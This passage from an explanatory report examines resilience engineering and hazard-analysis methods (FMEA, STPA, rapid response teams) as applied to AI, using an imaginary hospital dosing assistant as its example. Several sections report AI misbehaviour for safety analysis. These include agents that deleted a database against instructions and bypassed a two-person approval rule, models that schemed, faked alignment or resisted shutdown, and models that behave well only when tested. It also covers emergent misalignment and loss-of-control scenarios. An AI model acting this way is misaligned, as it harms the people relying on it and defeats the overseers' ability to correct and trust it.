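A former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil reached a bleaker conclusion in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The review gives its author's own opinion. Reliability engineers usually estimate risk from years or decades of equipment records and detailed causal models of the plant. AI companies have benchmarks, which measure what a model can do but not how often it will fail in use or why.

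The review compares the risks different fields accept. A well-run refinery accepts, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from any single source. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was higher than 3 in a million. For AI, the engineer uses a 2023 survey in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction at 5–10%. The lower figure is nearly 17,000 times Compton's limit.

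The engineer acknowledges that the survey figure covers a whole field rather than one project in one year. The comparison also sets a risk that Compton's colleagues could calculate from known physics against the opinions of survey respondents. The figures show that AI developers have nothing equivalent to Compton's calculation, but they do not establish how dangerous AI is.

The review also distinguishes *evident* failures from *hidden* ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not discover that the spare is flat until it is needed. Evident failures are usually easier to correct because operators can see that something is wrong. The engineer fears that AI training can turn evident failures into hidden ones. If developers catch a model deceiving them in a test and train it until it passes, they may have taught it to be honest or to deceive in ways the test misses. This is a problem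 for resilience as well, since people cannot respond to a failure they cannot see.

The engineer doubts that anyone could limit the damage from a hostile AI far more capable than people, and so favours an international ban on building one. A ban might cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and heavy investment in research might cut it by another factor of 10. Together, the largest of these reductions would lower the 5% estimate to 50 chances in a million, still well above Compton's limit. The engineer offers these factors only as very rough guesses, and knew of no major AI company that had published an estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions.

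### Whether people can respond in time

Resilience depends on speed. People can prevent a lasting loss only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm becomes irreversible.

The three steps on the left follow one after another. Their total time and the time on the right are both measured from when the failure starts. The table applies the condition to two imaginary failures at the hospital. In one, a faulty update makes the model draft doses that cause permanent kidney damage after six hours. In the other, an AI agent assigned to tidy patient records starts deleting them. Ten minutes later, the backup system copies the deletions and the records are gone.

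| | Wrong doses | Deleted records |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 300 minutes | 1 minute |
| Time to decide | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Time to act | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Total | 342 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Time until irreversible | 360 minutes | 10 minutes |

Staff stop the wrong doses with 18 minutes to spare. Most of their response time goes to noticing the error, so noticing it twice as fast would save two and a half hours, while a switch that worked twice as fast would save one minute. When the agent deletes records, an alarm sounds almost at once, but staff spend 40 minutes finding someone with the authority to stop the agent. A better alarm would not save the records, but software that stopped the agent as soon as the alarm sounded would cut the total time to three minutes, which is fast enough.

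The hospital could also gain time by keeping each day's backup disconnected for 24 hours, which would make even the 43-minute response fast enough. Faster agents would leave it less time. An agent that worked ten times as quickly might destroy the records within a minute, before the automatic stop had finished.

Automatic responses can be fast. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions against rules, contains any incident and repairs the damage. In its tests, checking took a small fraction of the agent's running time, and the response usually took about as long as the agent's task. But the system begins its check when an action triggers a rule, and it writes a new rule only after dealing with an incident. A novel danger that triggers no existing rule would not get this quick response.

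Real incidents show how people can run out of time to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 incidents from two public databases. In one, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's database in July 2025, despite an instruction to change nothing, and the founder learned of it only after the deletion was complete. In another, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a service offline for about 13 hours.

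Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can do about a failure depends on how much an agent does between points where a person is involved. Whoever deploys the agent chooses those points, so people using the same model can have plenty of time to respond in one setting and none in another. Public databases cannot show how often people stop agents in time, because failures caught early are less likely to make the news. They do show that whether AI meets the time condition depends partly on design.

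Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, apply similar reasoning to power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. They would let automatic systems balance electrical loads within milliseconds, because people are too slow. A person could supervise routine maintenance and step in. A person would have to approve any action that might cause major harm. In a crisis, people would set the AI's goals and limits.

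Some proposals leave crises to people because AI systems cope with the kinds of variation in their training data but can behave unpredictably in new situations. This division makes sense when a surprise unfolds over hours. But if an unfamiliar failure spread through a power grid in seconds, people would be too slow to respond and the AI could not be relied on to handle it. Fixed physical limits, such as a breaker that disconnects a line above a certain load, could still help.

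### Components that do not cooperate

Safety-II assumes that people vary their work because they are trying to do it well. That assumption would not hold for a model that pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

Suppose the supplier trains its model to produce drafts that pharmacists approve. Pharmacists usually approve a draft because it is correct, but a confident explanation also makes approval more likely. The model might therefore learn, without any malice, to write its most confident explanations for its most doubtful drafts. The pharmacist, seeing clear reasons and few obvious errors, would check less, and this normal way of adapting would become part of the problem. Studying the 9,999 orders that went well would mislead the hospital, because the model would have learned to make its drafts look correct.

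A model that could detect when it was being tested could behave well in every drill and differently afterwards, so managers would learn little from the drills about how it behaves in ordinary use. FRAM analysts would face the same difficulty if they assumed that a model's ordinary variations were honest attempts at the task. Whether they are has already come up as a question in practice with an AI coding agent.

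Organisations already deal with people who do not cooperate. Banks require two employees to approve large payments because one might be a thief. This measure targets a specific hazard and does not depend on either employee's good intentions. Similarly, the hospital's dose check blocks a dangerous dose whether the model proposed it by mistake or on purpose. Uncooperative components therefore weaken the case for adaptation more than the case for externally enforced constraints, provided they cannot tamper with the enforcement.

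*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which models schemed, pretended to share their developers' aims or resisted shutdown. These experiments show that models can behave this way, but not how often they do. A hospital can reasonably treat most of its model's errors as unintended, but a developer that lets a much more capable agent control the company's computers has stronger reasons to plan for deliberate misbehaviour.

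### Planning for loss of control

Gruetzemacher thinks people can prepare for incidents in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible", and that research has neglected this preparation in favour of prevention. For the extremely costly incidents, the proposal is to plan how to contain the AI, remove the threat and then recover. For the impossible ones, the only useful preparation is to change the world beforehand so that regaining control becomes possible, though still extremely costly.

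The plan for a damaging incident depends on its cause. In an accidental one, AI systems might compete for resources or react to one another too fast for people to follow. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading during a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor. They break the connections that keep the problem going, and operators can reset them after fixing the problem. If a breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected.

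An adversarial AI would work against the response, so people would escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they confirmed the threat was gone. They might begin by isolating one system, then shut down data centres or networks, and cut off electricity as a last resort. Ending these measures too early could let the AI start again, perhaps from copies hidden on ordinary devices. But widespread power cuts could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher therefore suggests using each level of response only when the AI is doing roughly as much harm as the response would.

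Gruetzemacher proposes physical and mathematical limits that even a very capable AI could not get around. Robots, for instance, could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from equipment under human control. Power stations could have manual shutdowns that no cyberattack can disable. Governments could also secure supplies of food and medicine, so that leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown when they needed one.

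The proposal answers the claim that nobody can prepare for a loss of control, but leaves large gaps. It mostly sets aside detection, which took up most of the time in the example of the wrong doses. It also does not explain how responders would tell an accident from an adversary, which they must do to choose a response. Finally, preventing impossible incidents starts with finding all the ways they could happen and listing every assumption that must hold, so this resilience plan depends on the kind of complete list that resilience engineers say nobody can write.

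Gruetzemacher calls resilience highly tractable because it requires neither slowing AI development nor working out how to align AI with human aims. That is plausible for circuit breakers, which industries already use, but less so for the rest of the programme. Gruetzemacher accepts that preparing to escalate would be politically difficult, and that it is unclear which organisation could take on preventing impossible incidents. The reliability engineer writing for MIRI would presumably add that physical limits protect people only if the AI cannot persuade someone to remove them, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges persuasion as a remaining danger.

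### Which harms people can recover from

Learning from a disaster requires survivors who can act on what they have learned. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes three outcomes that would rule this out: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. In the last two, people could survive and know exactly what went wrong but be unable to put it right.

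Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against assuming that any great disaster would cause human extinction. People live in many places and circumstances, and some could probably adapt even to an unprecedented global catastrophe. Anyone predicting extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability for any of the three outcomes.

Most harms from AI are less extreme, and whether people can recover depends partly on who is recovering.

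| Harm | Can the victim recover? | Can society learn and adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| A service outage, or deleted records with a safe backup | Usually | Yes |
| Money lost to an AI-written scam | Often, with insurance or compensation | Yes |
| A leaked secret | No, though the victim can limit its use | Usually |
| A death from a wrong dose | No | Yes |
| Extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent loss of influence | No | No |

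Resilience in the usual sense works well for the scam. The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* suggests enforcing laws against such fraud, improving spam filters and compensating the victims. It also cites road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing, helped by seat belts, airbags and changing attitudes to drink-driving. But this learning took decades, during which many people died, and it was possible because each crash killed only a few people and left everyone else free to change the cars, roads and laws.

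Some harms are hard to place in the table because they build up slowly. Gruetzemacher counts as an accidental loss of control the case in which people depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to manage without it. People would have years to respond, but there might be no single day when anyone could see that time was running out. If the hospital's younger pharmacists stop learning to work out difficult doses, the older ones can still teach them. Once the older ones have retired, the hospital will have to find teachers elsewhere, and there may be few left if every hospital has bought the same kind of system.

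## How many hazards an analysis finds

The case for general measures is stronger if careful analyses miss many hazards. Nobody has a complete list of a real system's hazards, so researchers cannot directly measure how many an analysis misses. Instead, they compare one list with another, or with incidents that the analysts did not know about. Some studies count failure modes, while others count safety requirements or what Leveson and Thomas would call causes, so their percentages are hard to compare.

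### Two hospital teams, one process

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) examined two FMEAs that teams at two large teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust carried out in 2009. Both teams analysed how staff use the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, and both divided the process into five similar steps, from starting the drug to deciding whether to stop it. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams also scored the failures very differently, so they would have recommended spending money on different problems.

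Each team found 50 of the 83 failures that the two teams found between them. Both teams seem to have understood the process, since a researcher who followed pharmacists around the wards for two weeks saw the same main steps that both had mapped.

Shebl and colleagues also compared the lists with the trust's incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of a kind the teams had listed. Neither team had listed the kinds of problem in the other nine. Two involved prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein, and seven involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem.

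The 59% is a rough guide. With so few incidents, the true share could plausibly be from about 40% to nearly 80%. Staff do not report every incident, and may notice a missed dose more easily than a slightly wrong one. The incidents that matched the lists caused minor harm or none, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the teams would have predicted a death.

Neither team listed omitted doses as a failure, although the trust's own incident reports recorded them. When the researchers showed the results to staff who had not taken part, only three replied, but one named further omissions, including allergy checks. Some unlisted hazards are therefore already known to someone in the organisation, and analysts can find them by reading records and asking more people.

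### STPA against older methods

A weakness in FMEA may not explain why the teams missed so much. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a car's collision-avoidance system, which warns the driver of a likely crash and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher found 21 hazards with FMEA, and another found 22 with STPA.

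The paper reports that the two methods found 13 hazards in common, but its detailed mapping matches 13 FMEA hazards to only 11 STPA hazards, because two broad STPA hazards each cover two FMEA hazards. Counting each of those pairs as one hazard gives 30 distinct hazards: 11 found with both methods, 11 with STPA alone and 8 with FMEA alone.

STPA gave more detailed causes, but the two methods found similar types of hazard. FMEA found many software hazards, which some of STPA's supporters had said it could not do. Since only one person used each method, nobody can tell whether the differences came from the methods or the people. The two hospital teams both used FMEA but shared only 20% of their combined list, compared with 37% for STPA and FMEA here, so who does the analysis may matter as much as which method they use.

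Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, reduced this problem by having the same people use every method. They divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. Each group applied the methods to three systems (train doors, anti-lock brakes and a device that warns pilots of other aircraft), one method per system, so that across the groups every method was used once on every system. The researchers then counted the software safety requirements that each method produced.

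| Method | Average share of the requirements reported | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 88 minutes |

These shares are percentages of the requirements the students reported, so they do not account for any that all three methods missed. The unrounded averages add up to exactly 100%, which would happen if the researchers added the three lists together without removing duplicates, or if no two methods ever produced the same requirement. The experiment therefore shows that STPA produced lists about a third longer than FMEA's in nearly a quarter more time, at least for students with little experience, but it does not show how much any method missed.

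The US nuclear industry has also compared methods. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for power companies, sponsored a study of how well the usual methods find hazards in digital control systems. One conclusion was that no single method was adequate. In response, Sandia National Laboratories developed a process that combines STPA with fault tree analysis.

*Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (Thomas, 2018) describes a blind test of STPA on the controls of a steam-driven pump that supplies water to a reactor. The system had malfunctioned at a real plant although no component had failed, and STPA identified the problem. In one of the STPA scenarios, a late signal could cause the controller to send more steam to a turbine that was already spinning too fast.

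A blind test is better evidence than an explanation written after the event. But the analysts listed more than a dozen possible causes for that one unsafe command, and a longer list is more likely to include the right one. Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, does not report how other methods did on the same event.

In a later project for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), 59 NRC staff attended expert-led sessions on STPA. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, reports that the staff found real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. But they were concerned about applications to license a system that has no diverse backup and whose safety rests largely on a claim that STPA, or a similar method, has found every significant hazard. They said they had no criteria for judging whether such an analysis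 was good enough, and that its quality would depend on the competence of the analysts.

### Estimating what two teams missed

The overlap between two lists gives a rough estimate of what is missing from both. Suppose the imaginary hospital asks two teams to analyse its AI drafts separately. One team lists 40 hazards and the other lists 30, with 12 in common. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30 hazards, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the hazards that exist, its 40 hazards imply a total of 100:

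40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 hazards, so they missed an estimated 42. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

The table shows the calculation for two of the studies. For the collision-avoidance system, two FMEA hazards that matched the same STPA hazard count as one.

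| Lists | First list | Second list | In common | Estimated total | Share found by the two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary hospital | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 | 58% |
| Antibiotics, two FMEA teams | 50 | 50 | 17 | 147 | 56% |
| Collision avoidance, STPA and FMEA | 22 | 19 | 11 | 38 | 79% |

The 56% for the antibiotic teams is close to the 59% of reported incidents that their lists covered. The match is partly luck, since the first figure counts kinds of failure and the second counts incidents, but by either measure the two teams together appear to have missed a large share.

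The estimate assumes that the second team is as likely to find a hazard the first team missed as one it found. Teams with similar training usually break this assumption, because the same hazards are obvious to both. Suppose there are 150 hazards, of which 50 are familiar to any pharmacist and 100 are obscure. Each team finds 60% of the familiar ones and 10% of the obscure ones, for a total of 40. On average, the lists will share 18 familiar hazards and one obscure one, so the estimated total is 40 × 40 / 19, or about 84. The managers would think the teams had found nearly three-quarters of the hazards, when the teams had found 61 of 150, or 41%.

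A hazard that neither team would think of has no effect on the estimate. The antibiotic teams both missed omitted doses, and their overlap did not reveal this. The hospital could reduce this problem by choosing teams with different backgrounds, perhaps with nurses and a patient on one and software engineers on the other.

Other errors make the estimate too high. Two teams may describe the same failure in different words, so that whoever compares the lists counts it twice. If the antibiotic teams had really shared 25 failures instead of 17, the estimated total would fall from 147 to 100. Teams using different methods may also find fewer of the same failures because each method directs their attention to different things. The estimate is also a count of hazards, whereas U in the budget model measures risk, so the 42 missing hazards could account for much more or much less than 42% of the hospital's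 risk.

### Findings made in hindsight

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites a pilot at Google as evidence that STPA can produce useful results quickly. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a Google service. They found defects, and Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done the analysis at the start. John Thomas also co-wrote Google's account of the pilot.

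The pilot is good evidence that STPA can find serious defects with modest effort, since it took two people working part-time for five months, or less than ten person-months. It is weaker evidence about how much STPA finds. Four incidents would be an impressive result if the service had had five, but not if it had had forty. An engineer who already knows about an outage can also more easily recognise its cause in a long list of defects. Before the outage, managers would have had to choose that defect for repair from a list of perhaps a hundred.

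A fairer test would be to seal the list of hazards when the analysts finish it. A year later, someone who did not write the list could count how many incidents matched a hazard on it, and how many of the listed hazards had led to no incident.

Mylius applied STPA to the situation described in a published sketch of an AI safety case, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The analysis added several kinds of scenario:

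- human, where a person's judgement is less reliable than the designers assumed
- organisational, where safety staff lack the authority to insist on a precaution
- operational, where pressure to finish work conflicts with safety
- technical, where software has a bug and no feedback reveals it

Most of these concern the people and the company around the model, which a safety case focused on the model's abilities could easily leave out. But the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so the additions do not show that a careful team overlooked anything. Mylius also accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. The demonstration covered only part of the system, following one of six losses and one of 18 hazards through to a few detailed scenarios.

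Mylius recommends that AI companies without a structured method run their own pilot, in which one or two people analyse a danger that already worries the company, compare the results with what its current methods found, and record the cost. This would be a better test than the published sketch because the company's own analysis would presumably be a serious attempt to find everything important.

### AI behaviour that surprised researchers

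Hospital staff could have found the omitted doses in their own records, but no one had recorded some AI behaviours until researchers came across them.

One is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time. The researchers discovered this by accident. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those researchers rated the real ones highly surprising.

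Betley and colleagues found that the effect disappeared if the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a security class. The model therefore seemed to be learning from the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself. Later in 2025, other teams produced the same effect with bad medical advice, and in much smaller models. Researchers at OpenAI linked it to a pattern of activity inside the model that is associated with immoral characters, and largely reversed the effect with a small amount of further training on good examples. Within months, developers could test for this previously unlisted hazard and partly treat it.

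Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported another surprise in July 2025. They made a model favor owls in its answers and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to favor owls, provided that both had started as the same model. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, and a developer who screened the training data for harmful text would have missed them because the data contained only numbers.

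An STPA constraint could have covered part of the danger from emergent misalignment. In 2024, an analyst who didn't know about this effect could still have written that a model must never give patients dangerous advice. But the analyst would have had little reason to retest the model's medical answers after someone trained it to write code.

These discoveries do not show how many more surprises to expect, partly because researchers are more likely to publish a surprising result than one everybody predicted.

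### What is known and what is presumed

A single team's list of hazards is almost certainly incomplete, because in these comparisons a second team or method nearly always added to it. None of the studies tested how many hazards would still be missing after several teams with different backgrounds had analysed the same system and read its incident reports. Presumably some would be, but the number is unknown. It is even less certain for frontier AI, because none of the studies compared two independent teams' lists for the same AI system.

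Incomplete lists are a reason to do more analysis as well as to take general measures. In the antibiotics study, the second team added 33 failures to the first team's 50. If the overlap estimate is right and further teams were equally good, a third team would add about 22 and a fourth about 14. But more teams would probably not have predicted emergent misalignment, because the experts in that survey did not expect it. For hazards of that kind, a developer needs experiments that might reveal them and a way to respond to those the experiments miss.

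An AI company could learn more about its own case by having two different teams analyse the same system, sealing both lists of hazards, and checking each later incident against them. The result would be closer to U than a count of hazards would be, because common problems would weigh more than rare ones. But a few years without serious incidents would provide almost no evidence about the rare, severe hazards that worry people most.

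## Whether adaptive capacity reduces accidents and can be checked

Resilience engineers have described in detail how people cope with surprises, but they have seldom measured whether their advice reduces harm. The imaginary hospital's managers would want to know whether it does before paying for a second pharmacist to cover rushes, because that pharmacist would have little to do most afternoons.

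### Cooper's critique

Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, argues that nobody has shown that resilience engineering makes workplaces safer. He groups Safety-II with two related movements, Human and Organizational Performance and Safety Differently, under the label "New View". He cites a review of 472 works on resilience engineering that did not report any that showed an effect on safety performance. Another review, of 46 works on safety management, found that quantitative studies of the approach's usefulness were "entirely missing". Cooper wants researchers to follow more than 30 companies for several years before and after they adopt these ideas, and to compare them with similar companies that do not.

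He also complains that the movements have produced no practical method of their own except FRAM. Briefings before a job and the right to stop work are older than Safety-II. If a company adopts the new ideas along with these familiar practices and injuries fall, nobody can tell which caused the drop. This is a good reason to want better studies, but it does not show the ideas are useless.

Supporters of New View define safety as the presence of good capacities, but Cooper doubts that measuring these capacities predicts accidents. Australian construction firms have tracked "positive performance indicators" since the 1990s, and researchers have rarely found reliable links between these and safety outcomes. Cooper adds that a high success rate can still mean many deaths. In 2019, 5,333 of about 125 million American workers died from injuries at work. If only 99.9% had survived, 125,000 would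 have died. (Cooper gives the actual death rate as 0.000000008%, but it was about 0.004%.) The example supports Cooper's point about success rates, but it doesn't show that studying failures kept deaths low.

Two of Cooper's other claims are weaker. He says resilience engineering is circular, because organisations work as close as possible to the limits of safety, fail, and then add the barriers and bureaucracy that New View opposes. That description fits poorly with Provan and colleagues, who want to reward teams for giving up production to protect a safety margin. Cooper also warns against handing safety decisions to workers. In deep-sea fishing, captains who decide alone keep fishing in ever more dangerous conditions, and fatal accident rates halve where formal safety structures exist. But he does not say the captains took part in a resilience programme, so the example is mainly evidence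 against working without rules.

Cooper specialises in behaviour-based safety, in which workers observe how safely their colleagues work. He ranks it among the most successful approaches in the history of safety science. Like Leveson, he thinks Safety-II's supporters misdescribe what safety engineers already do. His point about missing evidence does not depend on either opinion.

### Why hospitals find Safety-II hard to apply

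Cooper hoped to start an academic debate, but detailed replies seem scarce. Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues (2022), in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, do not mention him. They see value in Safety-II but agree with much of his main point. They find few studies that develop and test an intervention, and say that researchers using FRAM often struggle to show any improvement in the process they examined.

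One difficulty is turning a description of how people work into a change. Suppose analysts at the imaginary hospital discover that pharmacists check drafts faster in winter. Hollnagel advises dampening harmful variation, but Verhagen and colleagues point out that he doesn't make clear how to do this without returning to established methods that constrain people. The hospital could set a minimum checking time, for example, but that is an ordinary Safety-I rule.

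Hospitals also lack time to study ordinary work. Many already struggle to investigate their accidents, and ordinary work would add an almost endless number of cases. Verhagen and colleagues suggest extending investigations hospitals already do. After an error with a drip, investigators would ask what was ordinary about the case instead of what was unusual. Doctors who meet to discuss deaths and complications could also discuss patients who did well despite similar risks.

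Managers have little guidance on when to use each approach. Verhagen and colleagues recommend standard routines for repeatable work and more freedom for less predictable work, such as treating patients with several illnesses. Approving an AI draft could be either kind of work, depending on the patient.

Verhagen and colleagues think it seems paradoxical to judge Safety-II by counting adverse events, since it aims to strengthen abilities such as learning and responding. They suggest borrowing methods from education, such as portfolios in which a team documents and reflects on its abilities. A portfolio might help a team improve, but a hospital pays for these abilities mainly to protect patients, so managers still need to know whether fewer patients come to harm. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the proper way to compare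 organisations is by their accident rates for a particular activity over the same length of time. Researchers often cite aircraft carriers as highly reliable organisations, yet Dulac and colleagues say carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate.

### What the outcome studies found

*Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) reviews practical tools for applying Safety-II in healthcare. It leaves out FRAM because others had already reviewed it. The review covers 22 articles describing 16 tools, selected from 5,298 records. Most of the research was on whether a tool revealed how people really work, or whether staff liked it and felt better for using it.

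Only a few studies used objective measures. In one children's intensive care unit, staff received praise for prescribing antibiotics well, and antibiotic use fell by 6.5%. In an acute medical unit elsewhere, staff examined cases that had gone well and tried to repeat what had helped. According to the review, cardiac arrests there fell by more than half, but the rates it gives, 4.3 per 100 and 1.1 per 1,000, would mean a fall of 97%, so one of the rates is probably a misprint. Each result comes from a single unit, where other changes made at the same time could have contributed.

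Birkeli later led a controlled study of Learning from Excellence, the tool that researchers have examined most often. Staff report a colleague's excellent work, the colleague receives the praise, and a small team looks for lessons in some of the reports. *No effect of learning from excellence on patient safety culture* (Birkeli, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) compared a Norwegian surgical recovery unit that introduced the tool with an intensive care unit in the same hospital that did not. It used two annual staff surveys from before the change and two from after, with 255 responses from the recovery unit and 394 from the intensive care unit.

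After 16 months, there was no significant effect on work engagement, teamwork, working conditions or safety climate (how safe and open staff consider their unit). The estimates are imprecise. For safety climate, they are compatible with anything from a fall of about 40% in the odds of a positive answer to a rise of about 25%. The intensive care unit also had sicker patients and gained staff during the study. Since nobody measured harm to patients, the study is evidence against a large, quick improvement in culture from this tool, but provides little evidence about adaptive capacity in general.

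Interviews had been more favourable. Nurses in the recovery unit said the praise made them happier and more confident, although some worried that colleagues who received none would feel left out. The researchers cite a review of similar programmes in which 12 of 14 outcomes assessed through interviews and other qualitative methods were positive, but only 7 of 40 measured outcomes improved significantly. Staff enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence that a programme works.

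### Teams that respond to any emergency

The evidence on rapid response teams is better. Many hospitals already have these teams of critical care staff, whom a ward can call when a patient suddenly gets worse, whatever the cause. Ward staff can often call because they are worried, without knowing what is wrong. Verhagen and colleagues count these teams among the measures that fit Safety-II, and the teams are also a good example of a general measure.

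*Rapid response systems* (Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon, 2015) combined 29 studies covering more than two million patients. With a rapid response team in place, hospital deaths among adults were 13% lower and cardiac arrests 35% lower. But only five of the studies were randomised trials, had a comparison group or tracked results at many points in time. The rest compared results before and after hospitals introduced the team, so any other improvement in care over the same period would have made the team look more effective.

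*Long term effect of a medical emergency team on cardiac arrests* reports that cardiac arrests at one teaching hospital fell by 40% while staff were learning about the new team, before it started work, and by a further 23% once it had. Much of the benefit may have come from teaching ward staff to recognise trouble, which costs less than keeping a team on call.

Studies with comparison groups disagree about whether hospital rapid response teams help patients. Boris Jung and colleagues studied 137,251 patients at four hospitals in Montpellier (*French Intensive Care Society, International congress*, 2016). Unexpected deaths fell from 21.9 to 17.4 per 1,000 admissions at the hospital that introduced a team, and did not change significantly at the other three. But MERIT, a large randomised trial in 23 Australian hospitals, found no benefit, according to *Efficacy of a Rapid Response Team on Reducing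 the Incidence and Mortality*. In the background to its 2021 review, Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, still described the teams' effect on patients as unclear.

Rapid response teams may well save lives, but the evidence is inconclusive. They also get frequent practice: Maharaj and colleagues found an average of about 16 calls per 1,000 adult admissions, so a hospital with 50,000 admissions a year would expect about two calls a day. The signs they respond to, such as a racing pulse or fast breathing, are familiar. A team at an AI company that waits for a failure nobody has seen before would have neither frequent practice nor familiar signs to look for.

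### Questionnaires, drills and deliberate faults

An organisation with too few accidents to draw conclusions from can try to measure its adaptive capacity directly. Hollnagel's questionnaire, the Resilience Analysis Grid, covers four abilities: to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. An organisation adapts the questions to its own work, and staff rate how well it does on each. The hospital might ask how often the pharmacy revises its plans for working without the AI model. If the ratings for monitoring drop after the supplier changes the model, managers know which ability to examine.

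A high score means that staff believe they are prepared, but it doesn't measure how quickly they could stop the drafts. Staff also cannot rate their readiness for a danger they have never considered. Cooper cites a study that collected 28 indicators of resilience from 11 industries. The four in common use were management commitment, awareness, learning and flexibility, which also appear in older measures of safety culture. A high score may therefore reflect a well-run workplace more than any special readiness for surprise.

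Drills measure what people do. If pharmacists in a drill stop the AI drafts and write the first order by hand within four minutes, they could probably do it again in similar conditions. But many drills start with someone announcing an emergency, so they don't measure how long people take to notice one. Maharaj and colleagues report that patients often show signs of decline for hours before a cardiac arrest, with a median of six. Outside intensive care, however, nurses are unlikely to measure vital signs more than five times a day, or about once every five hours, so a team that reaches the bedside within three minutes in every drill could still arrive too late for a real patient.

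Detecting deterioration faster may help more than speeding up the team's response. In *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, a study of 4,402 patients, cardiac arrests fell from 14 to 2 and deaths from 8.1% to 6.5% of patients after a hospital introduced automatic alerts. This was another before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain part of the improvement.

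Software engineers can go further than a drill by causing real faults on purpose, which is called fault injection or chaos engineering. Netflix built a program that shuts down the company's servers at random. Engineers first define normal service, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding. They then break something that affects a small share of users, stop the test if service falls below a set limit, and fix any weakness they find. The hospital could delay a blood test for an imaginary patient and see whether the software warns the pharmacist.

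Engineers can repeat such tests cheaply enough to put a number on the result. Suppose a system survives 60 faults chosen at random from one class, such as the loss of a single server. If it really failed 5% of the time, it would survive all 60 with a probability of only

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046.

The engineers can therefore be about 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 5% of such faults. That confidence does not extend to other classes of fault, or to the system after a major update. Whoever chooses the classes may also leave out an important one.

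### Whether trust in coping weakens prevention

Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019), in *Variability*, worry that organisations will put less effort into prevention if they believe people will cope. This is more likely when "resilience" includes recovering after a failure, because a society can recover from almost anything. It can rebuild a collapsed motorway bridge, but Ale and colleagues question whether it should accept a significant chance of collapse as safe enough. Learning by correcting errors also requires the errors to happen first, and one may be fatal.

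The hospital's managers could easily make this mistake. In the earlier budget example, a team on call and a software check could each remove 1.6 units of risk. If the managers hired the team and cancelled the check because they felt protected, patients would be no safer than with the check alone. Ale and colleagues still think Safety-II seems more suitable for AI systems that change as they operate, and they look for a way to combine it with prevention.

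Supporters of Safety-II can answer that prevention already depends on coping that nobody records. Verhagen and colleagues describe a hospital secretary who used a personal checklist to review patients' blood-thinning treatment around the time of surgery, although this was not formally part of the job. When a plan looked unusual, the secretary phoned the doctors to ask whether they had meant it. A manager who looked only at the official procedures would not know this check existed, and might remove it by giving the secretary's work to someone else.

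Suppose the pharmacist in the imaginary hospital misses ten dangerous drafts a year, and nurses, who have no formal duty to check doses, catch nine of them. The hospital records one harmful error a year and credits the pharmacist. If managers then give each nurse more patients and the nurses no longer have time to check, ten errors a year will reach patients even though every official control works as before.

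The hospital can act on both arguments by finding out what the nurses do and giving them time to keep doing it, without treating their success as a reason for the pharmacist to check less.

### What a regulator can verify

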